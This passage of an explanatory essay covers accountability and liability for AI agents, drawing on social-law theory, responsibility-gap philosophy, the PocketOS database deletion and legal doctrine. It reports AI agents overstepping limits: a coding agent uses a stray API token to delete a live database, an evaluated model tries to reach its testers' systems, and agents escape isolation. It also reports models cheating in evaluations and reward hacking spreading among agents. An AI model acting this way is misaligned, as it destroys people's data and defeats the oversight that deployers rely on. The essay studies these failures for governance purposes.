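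Models from one company also varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), and Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. The test also did not compare each model with and without a written rule, so it cannot separate the effect of guidance from the rest of a model's training. Still, with a gap this large, a shop that switches its agent to a cheaper model may weaken every rule in the system prompt, even if the wording stays the same.

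The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran hacking exercises with explicit limits on what the models could do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break those limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took that action.

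User complaints suggest a wider range of failures than these tests cover. Reward Hacking in the Wild, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, but only 6% as reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of the tasks that went well.

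### From social laws to electronic institutions

Researchers were studying how to prevent and sanction misbehavior by software agents before language models existed. In 1995, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied robots that share a space and might collide. They proposed that designers fix "social laws" in advance, much like traffic rules, so that robots would not have to negotiate whenever two of them met. A useful law has to forbid enough to avoid collisions while leaving every robot able to reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that the robots would obey such a law, but proved that finding one can be computationally very hard.

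Later work on "normative" multi-agent systems dropped that assumption. Researchers wrote obligations, permissions and prohibitions in formal languages and designed agents that could reason about them. Some agents in Yan and colleagues' survey of these designs discard any action that would break a norm, while others can break norms but choose the plan that breaks them least.

Electronic institutions, which appeared around 2001, combined the two approaches, prevention and sanctions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes them as machine-readable lists of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. In an auction, for example, the software could ignore a bid from an unregistered agent and fine a winner that does not pay.

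Ghoroghi writes that researchers on language-model agents have begun to rebuild parts of this theory, for example in simulated markets with public rules. Bădică and colleagues warn against "reinventing the wheel", but some of the old designs won't transfer easily. The earlier agents had explicit goals and plans that a program could compare with a norm, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training that nobody can read that way. Checks on an agent's outward actions transfer better, because a payment request looks the same whatever produced it.

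### Prevention and the speeding driver

Prevention works without the agent's cooperation if every route to the forbidden action passes through a check, the agent cannot alter the check, and the check has the information it needs to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. Engineers can write the rules precisely in formal policy languages, but this does not block routes they overlooked.

In two incidents, guidance failed and the outcome depended on how well people had built the barrier around the agents. AISI gave a model an exercise that was impossible because of a setup error, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage, though AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be offline and isolated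 from one another, but Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

Even a perfect barrier can do harm if the rule it enforces is too simple. A driver may have to break the speed limit to get a badly bleeding passenger to hospital in time. A device that holds the car to the limit would prevent this. A speed camera lets the driver speed, and a court can cancel the fine afterwards.

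The device's designers could add an exception for emergencies, but they would have to decide how the car detects one. If pressing a button is enough, people will press it when they are late for work, but requiring the driver to call someone for permission would delay the passenger in a real emergency.

The shop's software has the same weakness. Its block on refunds after 30 days would also stop a refund for a heater that the manufacturer recalls on day 40. But the software can pass the request to a clerk, and a refund that arrives a day late harms nobody. Prevention is therefore best for actions that are hardly ever justified or that can wait for a person to review them.

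Ghoroghi, who writes about agents that run buildings, adds that blocking a command does not guarantee the result the rule was meant to protect. Software can refuse an agent's instruction to turn down the heating, and the room may still get too cold because of the weather or a fault. Ghoroghi therefore wants a tested fallback to take over after a refusal, and continued monitoring after an approval. Commands that are acceptable individually can also use too much of the building's shared capacity when combined. Similarly, a $50 cap on each refund does not limit the total if the agent can pay a hundred of them.

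### Penalties afterwards

Yan and colleagues show how a sanction can make an exception for emergencies. In their example program, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, the program records the obligation as unfulfilled and checks for an emergency. If there is none, it issues a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it or faces removal from the system. An emergency spares Alice the fine, but her obligation still counts as unfulfilled.

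Someone still has to define an emergency, because Alice would never have to pay if it could declare one itself. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, uses rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", such as the rule that certain printed paper counts as money in the European Union. Yan and colleagues' program would need such a rule, for instance that a logged call to an ambulance counts as an emergency.

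Sanctions deter only if violations are likely enough to come to light and the penalty is large enough. One design in Yan and colleagues' survey has agents weigh the cost of a penalty and the chance of detection before they break a norm. In the simplest version, an agent breaks the norm if

*g* > *p* × *s*

where *g* is the gain from the violation, *p* the probability of detection and *s* the size of the penalty. If a violation gains $10 and the fine is $40, an agent with a 20% chance of detection expects to pay $8 and breaks the norm. At 30% it expects to pay $12 and complies.

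A language-model agent might not weigh a possible penalty before it acts. A fine can affect its next action only if the software adds the fine to the text the model reads or the developer retrains the model. Ghoroghi writes that sanctions "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". A penalty may do more good if it falls on the deployer, who has money to lose and can tighten the agent's limits.

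Detection can spread the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Rejection is a mild penalty, so a heavier one might have worked better. Human legal systems publicise punishments partly to deter others, but with agents it may be safer to hide the details of a violation from the rest of the group.

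Penalties also come too late when the harm cannot be undone. A shop can tolerate a few wrong refunds until an audit finds them, but it cannot rely on penalties to protect its only copy of the customer database.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think that external rules cannot make up for the loss of human control when an agent is fully autonomous. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build agents that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

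1. As autonomy rises, control passes from people to the system. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale, the model at the bottom has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses between paths, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top it writes and runs new code.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing for the effect of autonomy on 14 values, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy, among others, grow with each level.
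3. An agent that is free to write and run any code could override the remaining human controls, because guardrails cover only what people foresaw.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and agents under partial human control offer a better balance.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The case strongly supports having people check before an irreversible act, but it has little bearing on an agent that can only pay small refunds.

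The second premise is plausible if nothing else changes. If the shop removes the buyer from its stock-ordering agent and adds no limits, the agent becomes riskier. But the shop can add limits when it removes the buyer, and the result may be safer than a tired buyer with no limits. Risk depends on what the agent is allowed to do and which outside rules constrain it, as well as on who is watching. Mitchell and colleagues partly grant this, writing that at the first four levels developers control the code an agent can use and can reduce security risks by, for example, blocking its communication with third parties. Their review collects claims about benefits and risks but does not measure how much risk each level adds.

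Much then depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels omits the phrase and puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. That would include a programming agent such as Claude Code, even in a sealed environment with a person approving every command, and the argument is weak against such an agent. If the phrase means that no outside limit remains, the conclusion is much easier to accept but covers far fewer agents. External rules also don't answer that conclusion, because such an agent by definition has none.

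The third premise looks stronger now than it did in 2025. An agent that can write and run code has many ways to look for a gap in the software around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents which act independently may need more rigorous safety verification and monitoring than those that follow a fixed procedure. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for new methods to verify that agents cannot override the limits people set. Until a deployer has good evidence that a code-writing agent will stay within its limits, the deployer has good reason to keep the agent away from anything whose loss would be unacceptable and to make sure a person can still shut the agent down.

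## Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

An agent that gets past its limits may do harm that no person ordered or expected. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some such cases it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He was writing about robots, lifts and medical software that learn, long before companies sold agents built on language models.

In Matthias's example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users learn what a product will do from its operating manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge, and this knowledge passes control of the product from the maker to the user. Matthias thinks this arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after someone has bought it.

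1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes how it behaves while it works, so its makers cannot predict or check what it will do in a given situation.
3. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
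4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will shrink over time, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a particular morning. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the system learns by making them.

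### Objections to the argument

People often blame someone who did not foresee the exact event. A landlord who ignores a faulty gas boiler cannot know which tenant will fall ill or on which night, but poisoning is the kind of harm that faulty boilers cause. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. Its makers only had to foresee that a robot that changes how it walks might hit someone, not that it would gallop.

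Matthias argues that statistics cannot supply the missing foresight, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But hardly any human activity comes with such a guarantee, and a manufacturer that knows the error rate can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although they require different amounts of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. If nobody deserves blame for the child's injury, someone may still owe the family compensation.

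The claim about learning fits most current agents badly, because the model stays the same until its developer trains it again. The developer can therefore test it thousands of times before release. Matthias's worry still partly applies, because nobody can tell exactly what a model has learned by inspecting it, and an agent will meet situations that no test included. But a person can control something without being able to predict it, as a dog owner does by using a lead without knowing what the dog will chase.

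Matthias is right that some machines work too fast for anyone to supervise, and that having an expert check every decision would often defeat the purpose of the machine. But he also counts supervision as impossible when it is ruled out "for economic reasons". A shop that finds it too expensive to have a clerk check refunds has chosen not to pay for supervision, and it can still limit what its refund agent may pay.

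A more general reply is that whoever delegates a task controls the decision to delegate it. The shop decided to let software pay refunds. If it knew, or could have found out, roughly how often the agent would make mistakes and what they would cost, it is responsible for taking that risk. Matthias partly anticipates this. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The lack of a safe alternative is plausible for a vehicle exploring Mars, but much less so for a toy dog or for a shop that paid refunds before it had an agent.

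Still, being responsible for taking a risk is not quite the same as being responsible for what follows. Suppose two shops use the same agent with the same sensible precautions, and only one shop's agent empties a seller's account. It seems unfair to blame only the unlucky shop. Matthias describes a technician who steers a non-learning Mars vehicle from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society pays for the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

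Harm caused by an agent could be an accident in the same sense if everyone had taken reasonable care. This is a smaller problem than the one Matthias describes, but it would be serious if such accidents were frequent and victims had to bear the losses themselves.

### Meaningful human control

Much of the work on closing the gap comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. If a drone picks its own target and kills civilians, there may be no soldier a court could fairly convict. Campaigners and many governments responded that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they did not settle what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that any autonomous system, military or civilian, must meet.

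- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A refund agent fails this condition if it pays anyone who claims to have been in hospital, because the shop cares whether the claim is true.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person also has to understand what the system can do and their own moral role in using it.

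A person who is merely present satisfies neither condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator can affect the outcome but has too little information to control it. An agent that runs all night unwatched, however, could be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and somebody understood it well enough before switching it on.

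Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base the theory on compatibilism, the view of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. On this view, handing a decision to a machine does not by itself end human responsibility.

The two conditions are requirements for designers, and they are most useful before anything has gone wrong. Afterwards, if no one understood a system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition, the theory shows that someone should have designed or deployed it differently, but not who. The tracking condition is also hard to verify in a language model. An agent may respond to the right reasons in every test and then ignore them in an unfamiliar situation. Some of the models in Kouremetis's hacking exercises cheated even under strict written prohibitions.

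### Many hands and the nearest human

Bovens's problem of many hands is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because many people did something wrong or careless, but each did only a little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex. People still expect an account of what happened after an accident, so the public may blame whoever was closest to it.

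In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as planned. Then a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Someone had left the valves on the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level either, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too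 much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error". The operators had made it much worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told staff to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that misled the people in it. Elish points out that the managers and designers were human too, yet "human error" came to refer only to the operators.

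AI agents could put many office workers in the same position. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes software teams in which agents write code faster than people can review it. Every change still gets formal approval, but the person with the authority to approve it can no longer understand it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a doctor who has to handle many more cases because an AI model helps with them. The doctor is still responsible for each case on paper, but has less time to exercise that responsibility.

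The way people talk about agents may also shift blame away from companies. Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, social scientists at the University of Warwick, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, rather than a quantity that a machine can have more or less of. Their 2025 paper *Agents without Agency* argues that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because the public may then blame the model for what the company built.

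Their argument establishes that companies have a motive to escape blame in this way, but not that any have done so. Calling an agent autonomous can also strengthen the case for holding companies responsible. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as something developers design into an agent, so "it acted autonomously" is partly a statement about what the developers decided. A deployer who knew that an agent was autonomous also had a clear warning to limit it.

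### From the operator's error to bad policy

Which human decision matters most depends on how much freedom the agent has. Zheng and colleagues describe what a failure usually means for accountability at each of their five levels of allowed autonomy. The last column of the table applies this to a shop that refunds $380 for a $38 kettle.

| Level | What a failure usually is | How the shop might lose the money |
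|---|---|---|
| A1 | An error in a single task, which the person who called the agent can correct | A clerk has the agent fill in one refund form and submits it unread |
| A2 | Advice that makes a human decision worse | The agent recommends $380 and the clerk pays it |
| A3 | An unwanted action, though supervision and the ability to undo it limit the harm | The agent pays $380 while the supervisor is watching another screen |
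| A4 | A mistake in the design | No one checks single refunds, and the people who set the limits forgot to compare refunds with prices |
| A5 | A failure of policy or governance | Managers gave the agent authority over all refunds without deciding who would review the results |

As autonomy rises, the decision that matters is made earlier, and usually by someone more senior, which counts against Matthias's conclusion. Nobody at A4 or A5 controls individual refunds, but the people who set the limits had weeks to think about them, while a clerk deciding on a refund may have seconds. Zheng and colleagues add that no agent should have more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for. For example, a shop that would not repay a seller for the agent's mistakes should not let the agent spend the seller's money.

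The scheme describes typical failures and is not based on a count of real ones. At A3, it leaves open whether the supervisor had a fair chance to notice. At A2, Zheng and colleagues want accountability to stay "squarely with the human decision-maker", which would put an engineer who could not check the advice in Elish's crumple zone. The levels cover only the organisation that deploys the agent, not whoever made the model or runs the systems the agent connects to.

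### Whether responsibility should follow control

Most of these theories hold that responsibility should follow control, meaning that a party should answer for a harm to the extent that it could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort or expense, given what it knew or should have found out. Reed and colleagues make a similar proposal, which divides responsibility by what each party contributed and could have prevented.

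The principle works well for an overloaded approver. If a manager has one person approve 400 changes a day, that person has very little control over any of them, so most of the responsibility for a bad change belongs to the manager who set the pace.

The principle gives a worse answer if "control" means only the control someone had at the moment of the harm. A shop could then reduce its responsibility by dismissing its supervisors and ignoring its records. To prevent this, the principle has to count control that a party could have kept but chose to give up, which is where the reply about delegation applies. It must also hold a party responsible for ignorance it could easily have cured.

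### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

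1. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes, when it found that a login credential did not match.
2. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers.
3. It needed permission to do that, so it searched for an API token, a string of characters that works like a key. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
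4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

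Railway's account, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command and the token but differs on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offered narrower tokens, that PocketOS's was of the broadest type, and that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, whereas Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site. He acknowledges that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay for software, and *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives this incident as the reason.

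When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the ways it had broken its rules, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns and may apologise to please the user. The rule against destructive commands that the agent quoted applies to Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the agent had sent its command to Railway. Crane calls the text a confession, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, and the agent cannot repay anyone.

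### Who should answer for it

The roles overlap in this case. Anthropic developed the model, and Cursor built the agent around it. PocketOS was the deployer, and someone there, possibly Crane, was the user who set the task. The rental firms were third parties with no control over any of it.

| Theory | Anthropic and Cursor | PocketOS | The person who set the task | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
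| Responsibility gap | Not to blame for a command they could not predict | Not to blame, as it did not know what the token could do | Not to blame | Perhaps to blame for not making a danger clear |
| Meaningful human control | Built an agent that did not respond to its users' reasons | Connected the parts without fully understanding them | Present, but not in control | Knew what the token could do, but not that an agent could reach it |
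| Many hands | Part of the blame | Part of the blame, and the easiest target for the rental firms | Perhaps a small part | Part of the blame |
| Moral crumple zone | May escape too lightly | May take too much blame | Most likely to take too much | May escape too lightly |
| Responsibility follows control | A moderate share | A large share | A small share | A large share |

The theories disagree most about Anthropic and Cursor. Nobody at either company could have predicted that this agent would respond to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume, and for Matthias that would probably be enough to excuse them. But they could have foreseen this kind of harm. Crane lists several earlier complaints about destructive actions by Cursor agents, and says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in a feature meant to restrain them. Cursor also advertised guardrails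 that could stop commands from destroying live systems. It isn't clear whether those guardrails were active at PocketOS, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so any estimate of the companies' share of responsibility is provisional.

The argument about learning machines does not apply to Railway's part. Its tokens and delete command were ordinary software that worked as Railway's engineers had designed it to. Only Railway could add a delay for commands sent by software. It already had one for commands given on its website and extended it to those sent by software within about a week, so the precaution was clearly feasible. In Railway's defence, many customers run scripts that rely on commands taking effect immediately, and it did offer safer tokens. I still expect most people to give it a large share of the responsibility for making the deletion so hard to reverse.

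PocketOS's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. Crane's post blames Cursor and Railway, and the blogger genxjamerican objects in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that it leaves out Crane. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary for programmers, criticises Railway for the all-powerful token and PocketOS for keeping it among its files. Elish's work is a reason to be careful about blaming PocketOS, which was the party closest to the accident and did not know what the token could do. But PocketOS had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. It chose to run an agent on a machine that held a key to its cloud account, and it could have kept a recent copy of its data with another company. Its customers had also trusted it, and had no say in its choice of suppliers.

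The title of Railway's post, "Your AI wants to nuke your database", is a small example of what Timaite and Castelle describe. It presents the software as having a desire and as belonging to the customer, although the post also admits several of Railway's own faults. Crane spoke of a confession for a different purpose, to show that Cursor's safety rules did not work. Describing the agent as a culprit shifted attention from the company that used it to the companies that sold it.

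The case also exposes a weakness in the principle that responsibility follows control. Railway could have prevented the immediate loss with a delay, PocketOS by storing the token elsewhere, and Cursor by blocking the command. Each precaution might have been enough alone, so no party can excuse itself by pointing to the others, and their shares of responsibility do not add up neatly to 100%. The principle identifies who is responsible, but a court or an insurer that needs to rank the parties or assign percentages must also judge what each party knew, what it had promised and how easily it could have acted.

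Matthias was right to the extent that no person controlled the agent's step from a mismatched credential to a deleted volume. But well before the agent started work, several people had made the decisions that determined whether that step could destroy a company's records.

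## How the law treats an agent's actions

An AI agent owns nothing and courts do not recognise it as a person, so nobody can collect damages from it. Anyone it harms has to connect its action to a person or company that can pay. Claimants often don't have to show that anybody deserved blame, so the legal question is easier than the moral argument about responsibility gaps.

A claim for breach of contract is usually the simplest. Suppose the online shop's terms let it charge independent sellers only for genuine refunds, but its agent refunds a customer $380 for a $38 kettle and charges the seller the full amount. The seller has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss of $342. It makes little difference whether a clerk or an agent sent the money, because the shop made the promise. Someone without a contract has to bring one of the other kinds of claim.

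| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Usual defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee or legal agent committed a wrong while doing the defendant's work | The employer or principal |
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The deployer, developer or user |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The manufacturer, which may be the developer |
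| Consumer protection | A business misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The business, often in a case brought by a regulator |
| Data protection (EU and UK) | A breach of the rules on personal data caused damage | The organisation that decided why and how to use the data |

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that judges often follow, requires both sides to consent and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. No court could enforce a promise against a model, even if the model produced the words "I agree".

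Greater autonomy in AI agents makes vicarious liability harder to establish. Under this doctrine, employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer took every care. The claimant first has to show that an employee did something wrongful. If a clerk carelessly approves a $380 refund, the shop is liable for the clerk's carelessness. If an agent issues the refund without human approval, no clerk was careless, and the software has no duty of care to breach. The claimant then has to look for an earlier wrong, perhaps by the employee who set the refund limits.

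Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. Courts may still have to decide what the person behind a program knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore trading platform led a customer's program to sell one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, and the customer sued. The Court of Appeal judged whether the customer had taken advantage of a known mistake by asking what the customer's programmer knew when writing the program, and it ruled for the customer. That approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it would reveal much less about an agent whose steps nobody wrote down.

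The best-known case about a chatbot was decided without resolving the question of agency. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for state senators, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, to buy a full-fare ticket to a funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because Moffatt had not asked for it before flying. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. According to the analysis, Air Canada claimed that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal used those words to describe what the airline's argument amounted to. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it could hold the airline liable without treating the chatbot as an employee or agent.

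### Proposals to treat AI agents as if they were

In *AI and Liability*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He points out that a company is liable for what its human writers, negotiators and doctors do. If it were not liable when software made the same mistakes, it would have a reason to replace those people with software even where the software was worse.

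Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, reach a similar conclusion in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If courts applied those rules literally, people could escape liability by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would instead have courts judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards. A court could treat a program as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or apply a standard such as reasonable care, which does not depend on intention. The people and companies that design and use the program would be liable, and replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower their duty of care.

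Courts would still have to choose between judging the agent's individual decisions and judging its overall error rate. The refund agent might make fewer mistakes than the shop's clerks but occasionally pay ten times the price of a kettle, which no competent clerk would do. If a court judges each decision by what a careful clerk would have done, the shop pays for that mistake despite the agent's good record. If the court judges the overall error rate, the seller may get nothing. Judging individual decisions is better for compensating victims, while the overall rate is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the shop may use the agent.

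Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law mainly to identify problems. Principals have long worried that an agent knows more than they do, has too much discretion or serves someone else's interests. AI agents raise the same worries. A shopping assistant, for example, might steer its user towards products sold by the company that supplies the assistant. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work as well on software. A bonus or the threat of dismissal may have no effect on it, its decisions are hard to interpret, and it may act too fast and too often for anyone to monitor. He argues for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activity visible and to settle who is liable for it.

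Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) would require AI agents to act with "a duty of loyalty to their user" and restrict commercial use of the user's data. Since an agent cannot pay for a breach, the duty would matter only if a court or regulator could enforce it against the supplier.

Three researchers at Harvard prefer to compare AI agents with animals. Their proposal, as Farrar describes it, sorts AI systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. A city's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its occasional mischief. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs stricter rules. Low-risk models that thousands of people copy and modify are foxes, and dangerous agents that nobody controls or answers for are wolves. Farrar presents the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as one version of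 the wolf scenario. Once OpenAI was known to be behind them, however, they were closer to escaped pit bulls, because they had an identifiable owner.

### How autonomy affects the other routes

To prove negligence, a claimant has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. When an agent acts alone, people make fewer decisions at the moment of harm, so the claimant has to concentrate on earlier ones, such as how much testing the deployer did, what it let the agent access and how quickly it could notice problems. These can be harder to discover because the deployer usually holds the evidence. Greater autonomy can also help the claimant, because a careful deployer should take more precautions if nobody will be watching the agent.

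The harm must be foreseeable, but courts usually require the defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm. If a company read about the PocketOS deletion and then gave an agent unrestricted access to its cloud account, it would have difficulty arguing that a similar deletion was unforeseeable.

Negligence law does not compensate people for harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if such care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence, the victim bears that loss, whereas strict liability would make the company pay even if it had not been careless. Courts in the US and England also often reject negligence claims by strangers who have suffered only financial loss. This is a serious obstacle for agents' victims, because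 much of the harm agents do is financial, with no injury or property damage.

**Product liability** depends less on the manufacturer's conduct than on whether the product was unsafe. In many American states, someone who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. An agent's autonomy makes it harder for the manufacturer to argue that the user's decision caused the harm, because the user may not have made one. But the claimant may struggle to identify a defect when no line of code is wrong and the same model behaves properly in the next run. A spending cap or a delay before the agent deletes data is easier to propose as an alternative design than a better-behaved model.

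American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed only where they concerned the app's design. Plaintiffs often bring several kinds of claim in case one fails. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT combines claims of negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

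**Consumer protection law** covers what a business tells customers and how it treats them. If a company advertises an agent as safe to leave alone without good evidence, the claim can be deceptive regardless of how the agent makes decisions. Under the US Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Consumers are less able to avoid injury when an agent acts without asking, so greater autonomy makes unfairness easier to argue. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, but many state laws allow them to sue.

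**Data protection law** adds duties for organisations when their agents act autonomously. If a lender's agent refuses a loan with no meaningful human involvement, EU and UK law give the applicant extra rights, including the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A lender that removes its human reviewers without providing for those rights gives the applicant another ground for complaint. To obtain compensation, the applicant still has to show that the breach caused damage, which can include distress. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy.

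### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

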